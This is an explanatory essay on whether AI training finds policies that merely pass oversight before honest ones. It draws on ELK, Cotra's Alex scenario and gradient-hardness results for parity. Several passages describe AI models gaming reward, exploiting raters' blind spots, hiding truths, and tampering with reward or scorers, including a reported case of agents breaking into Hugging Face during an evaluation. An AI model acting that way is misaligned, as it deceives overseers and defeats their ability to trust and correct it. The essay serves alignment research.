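# Does training find AI behaviour that merely passes oversight before it finds the behaviour we want?

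## The question and the terms it needs

Developers train AI models by scoring their behaviour and adjusting them to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The scores come from people, automatic tests or other models, all of which make mistakes and overlook things. AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their designers intend, therefore has to deal with models that score well without doing so. Some researchers expect this outcome because they think behaviour that merely earns a high score is easier to learn than the behaviour designers want. Part of the dispute is mathematical and concerns theorems about which functions neural networks learn quickly, slowly or not at all.

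### Two policies with the same score

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gives a simple case in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). A developer trains one AI system to do a task, such as making money, and also to answer questions about the world. The training questions are those that people can answer reliably. Suppose the system buys a stock because it expects a merger announcement, having inferred that executives of the companies have been in talks for a month. The developer would like to hear about the merger and the talks.

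A policy is a rule for what to do or say in each situation, and at least two policies fit the training data. One is to answer with what the system takes to be true. The other is to predict how a person would answer, and say that. The two policies give the same answers on the training set because people know the truth about every question in it. They differ on the merger because no outsider knows about the talks, so the second policy produces whatever an outsider would have guessed.

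The *evaluator* is whatever scores a model's behaviour in training. In this example it is the people who supply the answers, but it could also be a suite of software tests or a reward model, which is a second network that predicts human ratings. The *intended policy* is the behaviour the designers want, which here is answering truthfully. An *oversight-passing imitation* ("the imitation" for short) is a policy that scores as well as the intended policy wherever the evaluator can distinguish good behaviour from bad, but differs from it elsewhere.

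Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe how such a pair might work internally. In their imaginary system for guarding a diamond, a network predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a "reporter" attached to it answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They assume that both the network and the people who label the training data model the world with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. A reporter they call the direct translator converts the network's variables into human ones. If the network's variables record what is at each point in space, the translator searches the points for the diamond and answers "inside the vault" or "inside a robber's pack". The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, and works out what a person would conclude from them. If a thief tampers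 with the camera skilfully enough, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that all is well. If the training set contains only scenes that people fully understand, both reporters have zero error on it, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would find.

A *distinguishing case* could separate the intended policy from the imitation. It is a training input on which the two behave differently and the evaluator scores them differently. Such a case can favour either policy. Suppose the developer hires investigators to look into a few mergers and adds their findings to the training set. The policy of repeating an outsider's guess now loses points. Strictly, it is no longer an imitation for that training set, though a policy of predicting what the investigators will find might take its place. Suppose instead that the people who label the answers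 get one wrong. The truthful policy then loses a point to a policy that predicts their answers well, including the mistake. Christiano and colleagues mostly leave labelling mistakes aside, since the problem they study remains even when the labels are perfect.

*Reward-following* means choosing actions because the model expects them to score well, whatever the designers wanted from the task. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, call much the same thing reward-seeking. It is one way of passing oversight, but it is easily confused with imitation, in which a model predicts how a person would answer and need not represent its own score at all. *Physics of RL*, a post that builds a small mathematical model of reinforcement learning, points out that a system could earn high reward from a memorised table of good actions, with no concept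 of reward. The difference between seeking reward and merely earning it starts to matter once the model leaves training. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a competent reward-seeker has reason to find new ways of getting its score when they become available, whereas a model with a patchwork of narrower motives, tuned to its training tasks, is unlikely to pursue unprecedented strategies well.

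### How training changes a model

A neural network is a long list of numbers, its weights, together with fixed arithmetic that turns an input into an output. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) is the usual way of setting the weights. At each step the training program takes a few examples and measures the network's error on them. For every weight it then works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower that error, and how steeply, and it moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

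$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $w$ is one weight, $L$ is the error on the chosen examples and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this many times with other examples.

The designers' intentions affect this procedure only through the error. If two policies produce the same output on every training example, they have the same error, so nothing in the data favours one over the other.

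In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the evaluator scores them. The training formula sometimes depends explicitly on differences in score. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for training language models, samples several answers to one question and gives answer $i$ an "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

where $R_i$ is the answer's reward, $\bar R$ is the group's average, $\sigma_R$ is the spread of the rewards (their standard deviation) and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Answers above the average get a positive advantage and answers below it a negative one, as *NGRPO* (2025) explains, and training makes the former more likely and the latter less. Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, so their advantages are very nearly +1, +1, −1 and −1. If all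 four earn 1, every advantage is zero, and in the words of *F-GRPO* (2026) the group "yields zero learning signal".

Now suppose the evaluator can check the question, and two of the four answers come from honest reporting and two from predicting the evaluator. All four are right, so they get the same reward and the rewards don't move the weights. If one answer is replaced with a wrong one, the weights move, but the three right answers all get the same advantage (about +0.58), so the computation behind each one gets the same credit.

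Developers can try to create a difference in score by hand. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss one attempt, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The rationale is that a human simulator gives the same answer in any two situations that look alike on camera, while a direct translator's answer changes with the real situation. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the network's internal state as a random seed to pick a possible world consistent with the video, then describes that world. Its answers vary a lot but are no more honest than the human simulator's.

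When two policies have equal training scores, something other than chance probably decides which one the AI learns. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a popular account of the problem, suggests that the AI will settle on one for inscrutable reasons or by something like a coin flip, but *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes a case where the result is the same every time. A network learns to sort objects into two classes, where colour and shape both predict the class perfectly. When the experimenter swaps the colours, the network always turns out to have learned the colour rule, even though both rules had the same training score. The explanation offered is that the colour rule is "simpler and easier for gradient descent to implement", which may well be right but leaves open what "easier" means.

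### Three meanings of "easier to learn"

A policy can be easier to learn because training reaches it in fewer steps (updates to the weights) or because training needs fewer examples, and *learning speed* covers both. Fewer steps often means fewer examples, since $t$ steps use $tB$ examples when each step takes a fresh batch of $B$. But when training reuses the same data, the network can take many steps on few examples.

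The other meaning is a higher *selection probability*, which is the chance that the model has a given policy when training ends. This chance comes from the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. If a developer repeated a training run a hundred times with different random starts, and seventy runs ended with the imitation, the imitation's selection probability would be around 70%, regardless of how many steps each run took.

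The pessimistic argument is about selection probability, or how likely developers are to end up with a particular model. *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment*, for instance, asks how likely SGD is to produce deceptive models. Most of the relevant theorems, however, are about speed. In a typical example, *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi study whether networks learn faster when they get simpler examples before harder ones, and prove a gap in the number of training steps. A theorem of this kind gives the number of steps or examples a network needs to learn one target function. The alignment problem has two candidate functions that both fit the data, and the theorem does not compare how likely training is to find each one.

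A difference in speed may still affect how likely training is to select each policy. Suppose the imitation takes 1,000 steps to appear and the intended policy takes 10,000. If training stops after 5,000 steps, the developer gets the imitation. If it runs for 100,000, speed no longer determines the outcome, which depends largely on whether cases that distinguish the two policies keep changing the weights after the imitation appears.

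The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows how the two quantities can be kept apart. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reward-seeking and those that do not, and writes the expected reward as

$$p\,s_{\text{seek}} + (1-p)\,s_{\text{local}}$$

where $p$ is the share of reward-seeking attempts and the two $s$ terms are the average rewards of each kind. Each of the three quantities has a "learnability", a rate at which training can change it. The share of reward-seeking after long training then depends on these rates, but also on how common reward-seeking was at the start and on how much better it scored. On this picture learning speed is one influence on the final policy among several. The post calls its own assumptions possibly unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them, so it is better evidence for the distinction than for any particular prediction.

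### Functions on bits, and their degree

The theorems deal with functions whose inputs are bits. Writing a set bit as −1 and an unset bit as +1 is convenient because the product of several bits is then +1 if an even number of them are set and −1 if an odd number are. A product of chosen bits is called a *parity function*.

Every function on such bits is a sum of products of bits, each with a number in front, and there is only one way to write it so that no bit occurs twice in a product. The standard example, which O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, work through, is the majority vote of three bits:

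$$\text{Maj}(x_1,x_2,x_3) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2x_3$$

The order of the bits makes no difference here, so four rows are enough to check all eight inputs.

| Bits equal to −1 | Inputs of this kind | ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) | −½x₁x₂x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | +3/2 | −1/2 | +1 |
| one | 3 | +1/2 | +1/2 | +1 |
| two | 3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| three | 1 | −3/2 | +1/2 | −1 |

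To see why this works for any function, take a single input, say (−1, +1, −1). The expression

$$\frac{1-x_1}{2}\cdot\frac{1+x_2}{2}\cdot\frac{1-x_3}{2}$$

equals 1 on that input and 0 on the other seven. Multiply it by the value the function should have there, do the same for the other inputs, and add everything up. The sum agrees with the function everywhere, and after multiplying out, any squares disappear because $x_i^2 = 1$.

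The number in front of a product is the average, over all inputs, of the function times that product, so it measures how well the product predicts the function. Majority agrees with $x_1$ on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so the number in front of $x_1$ is (6 − 2)/8 = ½. Majority agrees with $x_1x_2$ on half of the inputs, so the number for that product is 0 and it does not appear in the formula.

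The *degree* of a function is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any term of the sum. Recent work on language-model architectures, such as *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), uses the same definition. Degree alone does not measure how hard a function is to learn. Majority on three bits and the parity function $x_1x_2x_3$ both have degree 3, but a learner that uses only $x_1$ already gets majority right three times in four, while one that uses any one or two bits does no better than guessing on parity.

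Degree also depends on what counts as an input. If a network already computes $z = x_1x_2x_3$, then parity equals $z$ and has degree 1 in $z$. Similarly, if one bit represents whether the model takes a claim to be true and another represents whether the evaluator will believe it, then the truthful policy and the imitation both have degree 1 in those bits. As functions of the raw input text, either might be enormously complicated, and we can't tell from the definitions which is more complicated.

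### Where the views part

The pessimistic view is that training finds the imitation first and, as theorems on how hard parity is to learn suggest, may never reach the intended policy. Some accept that the intended policy may be complicated but argue that a network can learn it in steps, as it can learn a *staircase function*, a sum such as $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ in which each term adds one new input to those already used. Others think honesty is easier from the start, because a model that already has a picture of the world only needs to report it. They disagree on three questions. The first is whether honesty has the structure that makes parity hard. The second is whether results for networks with random starting weights apply to language models, which are pretrained on large amounts of text before being fine-tuned on chosen examples or rewards. Pretraining may therefore give honest behaviour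 a substantial probability (its *coverage*) before fine-tuning starts. The third is whether taking longer to learn a policy makes it less likely that training ends with that policy.

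## The view that training finds the imitation first

Much of the pessimistic view's vocabulary comes from *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano's post about the AI system that trades stocks and answers questions. Christiano contrasts the intended policy with what he calls the *instrumental policy*, which is to "game the loss function" (the loss is the error that training reduces). A model with the instrumental policy answers well only because good answers lower the loss. The term covers both the imitation and reward-following. Christiano often has in mind a model that games the loss for its own sake, not to gain influence later.

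He gives two reasons why training might produce such a model. First, the training answers may contain predictable errors, in which case a model that reproduces the errors gets a lower loss than an honest one. Second, a model that already predicts people as part of its main task can reuse that ability to guess their answers, whereas honesty may require new machinery for translating its internal states into ordinary language. He offers these as worries to investigate. Many of the optimists he has talked to expect smart enough models to report their beliefs honestly, and he wants to find the simplest case where that fails before concluding that the problem is hard.

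Later writers have added to both reasons, and their case now mixes three kinds of argument. Arguments from wrong labels are about which policy scores better, arguments from description length are about which takes more information to specify, and arguments from learning speed are about which training reaches sooner. Only the argument from learning speed bears directly on whether training finds the imitation first, and pessimists have developed it least.

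### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Suppose people label 10,000 training questions and get 200 of them wrong, and 150 of the mistakes follow a pattern, such as trusting a misleading camera angle. An honest model that knows every answer disagrees with the labels 200 times, while a model that predicts the labellers well disagrees only about 50 times, on the unpredictable slips. Each of the 150 patterned mistakes is a distinguishing case that favours the imitation, and the longer training continues, the more often these cases push the weights towards it.

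The fullest version of this argument is Cotra's 2022 paper *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. In it, she imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex by reinforcement learning, largely on human ratings, until Alex can do scientific research by itself. She assumes that Magma builds the most powerful model it can, that this training method is enough to reach that ability, and that Magma takes only basic and obvious safety measures. She argues that a model this capable would understand its situation in detail, including that people rate its behaviour and what those people tend to overlook. It would learn some of this from the ratings, and Magma would teach it much of the rest to make it a better assistant.

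Alex would then have many chances to gain by deceit. When the raters are wrong about something, agreeing with them scores better than telling the truth. In Cotra's example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored better by hiding a discovery that the Earth orbits the Sun. Less blatantly, Alex might make Magma's supply chain more efficient from day to day, which raters notice, while making it fragile in a rare shortage, which they don't. Cotra calls this "playing the training game", and it amounts to reward-following. Her argument doesn't require Alex to value reward for its own sake, since a model with some other long-term goal could also have reason to score well.

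The argument can be put as an inequality. Let $R(s,a)$ be the score that action $a$ can expect in situation $s$. A perfect reward-follower always takes the best-scoring action, so in every situation

$$\max_a R(s,a) \;\ge\; R(s, a_{\text{honest}})$$

The two sides of the inequality are equal only where honesty is itself a best-scoring action. Averaged over training, honesty can therefore at best tie with reward-following, and it falls short if deceit scores higher in even one kind of situation. Cotra reaches the same conclusion through a verbal argument. The inequality assumes that the reward-follower predicts scores perfectly. A real model sometimes misjudges the raters, gets caught, and loses points that an honest model would have kept. Which approach scores higher therefore depends on how well the model understands its evaluators, and a weak model might do better by being honest.

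In the *Appendices* to her essay, Cotra considers several ways Magma could try to remove the situations in which deceit is rewarded. One is to have Alex talk to people who believe the Earth is flat while better-informed people rate its honesty. Alex would learn not to flatter the flat-earthers, but it could still act as though the best-informed raters Magma could plausibly employ were watching, and exploit their mistakes. Another is to stage temptations, such as an apparent chance to hack the website where raters enter their scores, and to punish Alex for taking them. Alex would become warier, but if it found a software flaw that only knowledge no human has could reveal, it could be fairly sure that nobody had planted the flaw as a test. Cotra expects such measures to make Alex behave well in ordinary situations. She thinks they would change which strategy scores best, but that honesty still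 wouldn't be the best-scoring strategy.

Cotra also describes the kind of experiment that would change her mind. Researchers would take a pretrained model that can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead because "seeking purple" is more natural for gradient descent. They would have to do this many times in different domains. She treats the highest-scoring strategy as the default, so anyone who expects training to produce honesty despite its lower score has to identify a particular way in which gradient descent is suboptimal.

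Cotra's argument is much weaker when honesty and reward-following score the same. She suspects that reward-following would still be more likely, but says that defending this is beyond the scope of the essay. In the *Appendices* she grants that if honesty earned almost as much reward, training could possibly favour it for being simpler or more natural. She is confident because she expects reward-following to earn much more than honesty, given people's large blind spots.

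Supporters can also point to behaviour in current systems. In a 2025 paper on training models not to pursue hidden goals, Apollo Research and OpenAI described reward-seeking in models' written reasoning. OpenAI agents also broke into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

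These sightings are evidence that reward-following occurs in real models, but they don't show that it was easier to learn than the intended behaviour. Suppose a model attempts a programming task four times. Three honest attempts fail, and the fourth gets full marks by gaming the tests. Under the GRPO formula, the fourth attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the honest ones get about −0.58 each. Training then makes gaming the tests more common, even if it is harder to learn, because only that attempt was rewarded. Reward-seeking may also have been common before fine-tuning, since pretraining text contains plenty about scores and how to raise them. And a model may write about its scorer without this having much effect on what it does. To isolate learning speed, an experimenter would need to start with two policies that are equally common and score equally well, then see which becomes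 dominant sooner under training.

### When the labels are perfect

If the labels contain no mistakes, the imitation scores no better than the behaviour we want, so the pessimist needs another reason to expect training to find it first. Christiano and colleagues look for one in the internal structure of their two reporters, the direct translator and the human simulator. They ask whether developers could get the translator by penalising complexity, which means adding a term to the loss that grows with the amount of information a reporter contains.

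The simulator has to contain a person's entire model of the world and a method for reasoning with it, even to answer one question, while the translator only needs a rule for each human concept. But the translator's size depends on the predictor's model as well as the human's, unlike the simulator's, which depends only on the human's.

To count the people in the room, the translator can pick out the people directly if the predictor represents the world as solid bodies. If the predictor represents molecules, the translator must first identify which molecules make up a body, and a predictor that uses atoms or the fields of fundamental physics adds further steps. The simulator still applies the same human model to the same kind of video. In the worst case, the translator keeps growing as developers scale up the predictor, until it is more complex than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues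 admit that the physics example isn't very realistic and that this growth could not continue for ever, because the physical world has finite complexity. They worry more about networks whose internal variables don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise, and they think translation may already be quite complex for existing networks.

Whether the simulator stays the same size depends on which human it simulates. Developers can enlarge the training set by giving labellers AI assistants that help them do science, so that they can label cases an unaided person would get wrong. The simulator then has to reproduce the judgement of labellers who know everything they could learn within the developer's budget. A bigger budget pays for both a bigger predictor and better-informed labellers, so the simulator grows too.

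A pessimist could answer that what people can learn by doing science may level off while the predictor keeps growing, or that the assistants may share most of their weights with the predictor, in which case the network already contains much of what the simulator needs. Christiano and colleagues also argue that gradient descent may acquire some kinds of knowledge with fewer resources than science does. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts how proteins fold, with a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does, and find it very plausible that the explainer would take far more resources to train. If so, the labellers' understanding falls behind the predictor's as budgets grow. The example makes this argument believable but doesn't measure how fast either the labellers' understanding or the predictor's grows.

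*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which reports work done with Christiano, states the comparison more exactly. It considers two models that share a world model $W$ and a procedure for drawing conclusions from it, and differ only in the last step. The honest model has a function $f_+$ that turns the conclusions into plain language. The mimicking model has a function $f_-$ that looks among the conclusions for one of the form "a person would answer this question with $a$", and outputs $a$. Suppose training chose between models that fit the data perfectly by how simple they are, with each extra bit of description halving a model's prior probability. The shared parts cancel, and the honest model is the more probable one if

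$$C(f_+ \mid W) < C(f_- \mid W)$$

where $C(f \mid W)$ is the number of bits needed to specify $f$ for someone who already has $W$. If honesty needs ten more bits than mimicry, it starts out about a thousand times less probable ($2^{10} = 1024$).

Without $W$, the mimic's function is clearly shorter, because it can pass the question to the simulated person as a string of characters, while $f_+$ has to understand the language. But a world model with people in it presumably contains a lot of information about how people use language, which $f_+$ can use. The post concedes that this could very plausibly cancel the mimic's advantage, though honesty would still need a further advantage to win. It then describes two cases where this might not happen. If $W$ represents people as collections of neurons, there may be no easy way to extract their language from it. If $W$ instead contains a ready-made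 account of how people reason in words, that account will include their biases, and a function that copies it will repeat their mistakes. The post then assumes that mimicry keeps its advantage in order to study solutions to the problem, so this assumption isn't evidence that the advantage exists.

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising the time a reporter takes to compute an answer, which favours the translator in some cases. This time is unrelated to how many steps training needs to find the reporter. A simulator has to reason through a human model for every question, whereas the translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done, and this saving may grow with the predictor. The advantage disappears if the simulator can do the reasoning in the training examples with little computation. Even so, they consider this penalty more hopeful than the complexity penalty and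 cannot rule out that a well-chosen dataset would make it work.

They also describe how time pressure could backfire. In their example, a thief tampers with the camera so skilfully that no one will ever notice, and intends to steal the diamond only if the theft can go undetected. After the tampering, the network may not yet have computed whether the theft will happen, but it can already compute that people will believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it has established either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so can answer earlier than an honest one. If this shortcut ever saves time during training, a penalty on time favours it.

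*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* treats the simulator as one example of a reporter that reasons for itself instead of reading the answer from the predictor, and disputes the common reading that the reporter wants to look good to people. Such a reporter has learned from questions that people can answer, so it can't answer much harder ones, whatever its aims. The post argues that if the dataset is perfect, "figure out the answer" is a simpler objective than "predict what people think", since a model with the second objective has to reason like a person and also represent that it is predicting one. If that is right, the pessimist can't assume that honesty is the more complicated aim, and has to claim instead that connecting the reporter to the predictor is more complicated than letting the reporter reason alone.

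Much of the literature on the problem relies on that claim. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for training honest reporters, and several of its counterexamples assume that the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator. One group of proposals would detect a simulator by checking whether its workings help another model predict human behaviour. The counterexample is a simulator whose workings have been deliberately scrambled so that it passes the check. If the original simulator was simpler than the translator by a wide enough margin, the scrambled one is still simpler. The Center looks for methods that work in the worst case, so a counterexample only has to be possible. Predicting what training will *probably* produce requires evidence that the assumption is true of real networks, which the counterexamples do not provide.

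### A simpler policy that scores slightly worse

With perfect labels, the translator and the imitation score equally, so training finds the imitation only if something other than the score favours it. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that training might still settle on something simpler even if the training data single out aligned behaviour as the unique best solution. This simpler policy behaves as intended on most inputs but skips many of the exceptions and fine moral distinctions in the full specification. Strictly, it isn't an imitation, because the evaluator can distinguish it from aligned behaviour and scores it slightly lower.

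Their mathematics comes from singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's account of statistical models in which many different settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour. Most of its results concern Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting fits the data. Let $U$ be a region of settings around a simple, misaligned solution, and $V$ a region around a complex, aligned one. After $n$ examples, and leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of $U$ is

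$$\log\frac{p_n(U)}{p_n(V)} \approx n\,(\ell_V - \ell_U) + (\lambda_V - \lambda_U)\log n$$

Here $\ell$ is a solution's average loss per example, and $\lambda$ is its *local learning coefficient*, a measure of complexity. A simple solution has a low $\lambda$, which corresponds roughly to a broad basin in the loss, where many nearby settings of the weights do about as well. The first term grows in proportion to $n$ and counts against $U$, because $U$ fits the data worse. The second term grows only with the logarithm of $n$ and favours $U$, because $U$ is simpler.

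To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher per example and its learning coefficient is 5 lower. After 1,000 examples the two terms are −10 and about +34.5, so the simple solution is overwhelmingly more probable. After 10,000 they are −100 and about +46, so the aligned solution is overwhelmingly more probable. The two are equally probable at about 4,170 examples. If the loss gap were ten times smaller, the simple solution would remain more probable for much longer. This case is worrying because a policy that goes wrong only in rare situations has a small loss gap almost by definition.

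The formula describes Bayesian learning, but networks learn by SGD. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hypothesise that SGD after $t$ steps prefers the solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer after some number of examples that rises with $t$. As support, they cite experiments by Carroll and colleagues on small language-model-style networks that learn to fit lines to data. As the hypothesis predicts, training approached a simpler solution first and later converged on a more complex one. But the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one had memorised its training tasks. The experiments support the idea that simple solutions tend to come early, but they give no reason to think that the early solution is the bad one.

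That part of the argument depends on human values being complicated, so that a faithful policy needs many rules and exceptions while a rough one needs few. This seems reasonable for a policy that has to follow thousands of pages of specifications, the case Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues have in mind. It is less obvious for answering questions honestly, where the intended policy might be a short rule added to what the model already knows. The formula also implies that training favours the aligned solution given enough data, provided that the data distinguish it from the imitation. If the labels are wrong, adding data favours the imitation instead.

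### Learning speed

A function with a short description is not necessarily fast to learn. A parity function of fifty bits can be extremely hard to learn by gradient descent, even though it takes only one line to write down. Writing down a weighted sum of a thousand inputs takes a thousand numbers, yet it is one of the easiest things for gradient descent to learn. So even a proof that the simulator is simpler than the translator would not show which of them training reaches first.

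Christiano's point about reusing machinery is easier to turn into a claim about speed. If a network already computes what a person would say, training only has to connect that result to the output, which might take few steps. To get the behaviour we want, training would have to build a translator from the network's concepts to ours. But a network that trades stocks well also computes facts about companies, and training might connect those to the output just as quickly if the network represents them in a form close to human concepts. The argument therefore supports imitation coming first only where the network's concepts are far from ours.

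Cotra makes her most explicit statement about speed in *Appendices*. She is answering the suggestion that Alex might learn that tricks are wrong while it is still too weak to get away with them, and keep the lesson afterwards. She replies that pretraining will already have given Alex a good grasp of reward in reinforcement learning, for instance from many papers about it, so Alex "may latch onto the policy of maximizing reward nearly immediately". She adds elsewhere that if Alex once tried tampering with its reward and succeeded, the next update would strengthen whatever had led it to try. This second remark is only partly about speed, since the update is large because the tampering brought a high reward. The first is an argument about learning speed, but it is weaker than it seems, because the same pretraining text is full of people telling the truth and being praised for it, which would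 give honesty a head start too.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also hypothesise about the order in which solutions appear, but only that simple ones tend to come before complex ones. Neither they nor Cotra estimates how many steps training would take to find the intended policy. The theorems about parity are the main possible reason to expect a very large number.

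## What parity results prove, and how far they support the pessimistic view

Parity functions are a clear case where the data favour a rule and gradient descent still fails to find it. This makes the claim that training may never reach the intended policy much stronger.

### The sparse parity problem

Suppose someone secretly picks three bits out of a hundred. A learner receives random strings of a hundred bits, each with a label equal to the product of the three secret bits (written, as before, as +1 and −1). The learner has to predict the labels of new strings. In general there are $n$ bits and a hidden set $S$ of $k$ of them, and the label is

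$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

This is the *sparse parity problem*, "sparse" because $k$ is much smaller than $n$.

The learner doesn't need much data. There are 161,700 possible sets of three bits from a hundred, and each labelled string rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so after about twenty strings the right set is probably the only one left. With ten hidden bits there are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ possible sets, but fifty strings are almost certainly enough.

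Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, lets the learner find the hidden set without checking the candidates one by one. Let $b_i$ be the $i$th bit of a string, and let the unknown $s_i$ be 1 if bit $i$ belongs to the hidden set and 0 otherwise. The string's label shows whether $s_1b_1 + \dots + s_nb_n$ is odd or even, which gives one linear equation in the unknowns. With four bits, suppose the string 0010 has an odd label, 0110 an even one, 1100 an odd one and 0001 an even one. Then 0010 gives $s_3 = 1$, so 0110 gives $s_2 = 1$, so 1100 gives $s_1 = 0$. Since 0001 gives $s_4 = 0$, the hidden set is bits 2 and 3. With a hundred bits, slightly more than a hundred random strings are nearly always enough, and the computation takes a fraction of a second.

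Elimination needs correct labels, since one wrong equation can spoil the whole solution. If a random share of the labels is wrong, no known algorithm runs in time $n^{o(k)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $k$, according to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025). But the problem is easy with correct labels, so if neural networks struggle with it in that case, the cause is the way they learn.

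### Why the gradient carries so little information

Gradient descent improves a rule by small changes, which works best if a partly right rule scores better than an entirely wrong one. Suppose the hidden set is {1, 2, 3} and the learner guesses {1, 2, 4}. The guess gives the right label when $x_1x_2x_3 \cdot x_1x_2x_4 = +1$. The squares equal 1, so the product is $x_3x_4$, which is +1 half the time. Any two different sets agree equally often, so a guess with two of the three bits right scores no better than one with none right. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023) point out in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* that the score of a wrong guess therefore gives no information about how close it is to the hidden set.

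Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turn this into a bound that holds for any network architecture. Let $p_w(x)$ be the network's output, $h$ the hidden parity, and $L_h = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[(p_w - h)^2]$ the error, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs. The slope of the error in weight $w_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_h}{\partial w_j} = \mathbb{E}[p_w\, g_j] - \mathbb{E}[h\, g_j], \qquad g_j = \frac{\partial p_w}{\partial w_j}$$

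The term $\mathbb{E}[p_w g_j]$ is the same whichever set is hidden, so everything the gradient reveals about the set is in $\mathbb{E}[h g_j]$. Write $g_j$, like any function of the bits, as a sum of products with a number $c_S$ in front of each. Then $\mathbb{E}[h g_j]$ is just the $c_S$ for the hidden set. If we square the sum and average over inputs, the cross terms vanish, because different products are uncorrelated, and what remains is

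$$\mathbb{E}[g_j^2] = \sum_S c_S^2$$

All the possible hidden sets therefore share a fixed total. If there are $|H|$ candidates, the average of $c_S^2$ over them is at most $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]/|H|$. Adding up over all the weights gives the theorem:

$$\operatorname*{average}_{h \in H}\; \lVert \nabla L_h - \overline{\nabla L} \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{G^2}{|H|}$$

Here $\overline{\nabla L}$ is the average gradient over the candidates, and $G^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert \partial p_w / \partial w \rVert^2$ measures how sensitive the output is to the weights.

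The typical size of the signal is at most the square root of the bound, which is about $G/400$ for three hidden bits among a hundred and about $G/4{,}000{,}000$ for ten. A larger or better-designed network can change $G$, but not the number of candidates.

Such a weak signal is easily lost in sampling noise. A gradient computed from $B$ examples has a random error of roughly $G/\sqrt{B}$, so shrinking the error to the size of the signal takes about as many examples as there are candidate sets, or about 17 trillion for ten hidden bits. This estimate is rough, because a learner can need fewer examples if the signal is concentrated in a few weights. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) proves that a two-layer network trained using only the signs of the gradients learns the parity with batches of about $n^{k-1}$ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.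 For three hidden bits in a hundred, that is 10,000 examples per batch.

The difficulty extends to any learner that works from approximate averages over the data, which theorists call a statistical-query learner. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) uses this framework as the benchmark for its experiments on parity. If each average is accurate to within $\tau$, a query can correlate noticeably with only about $1/\tau^2$ candidates. The paper's appendix derives from this that a learner making $T$ queries needs $T/\tau^2 \ge \Omega(n^k)$, where $\Omega$ hides a factor that does not depend on $n$. With $\tau = 0.01$, a query can test about 10,000 candidates at once, so finding three hidden bits among a hundred takes at least 17 or so queries, and finding ten takes at least about 1.7 billion.

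Networks do fail in the way the bound suggests. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer to compute the parity of an unknown subset of its input bits, which could be any subset. By around 30 bits, which have about a billion subsets, the network did no better than chance within a reasonable training time.

One exception matters more in theory than in practice. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that SGD can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn, including parity, if it uses one example per update on a network whose structure and starting weights are specially chosen. The network in effect runs the other algorithm. Cornacchia and Mossel call this network "rather unconventional", and it has to be designed deliberately. Hardness returns when training averages over large batches and the gradients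 have limited precision.

### What happens when networks train on small parities

The bound allows networks to learn small parities, and Barak and colleagues found that they can. They trained 15 kinds of network, most of them ordinary two-layer networks or variants with unusual activation functions, on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four hidden bits. They varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024 and tried three loss functions and three distributions of starting weights. In every combination, for some choice of step size, at least 5 of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, also succeeded but needed batches of at least 16.

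The number of steps grew roughly as $n$ to a power proportional to $k$, close to the theoretical limit. If it grew exactly as $n^k$, doubling the length of the strings would multiply the number of steps by 8 for three hidden bits and by 1,024 for ten. Barak and colleagues also found that the exponent increases on longer strings, so extrapolating from their small cases probably underestimates how many steps large ones need.

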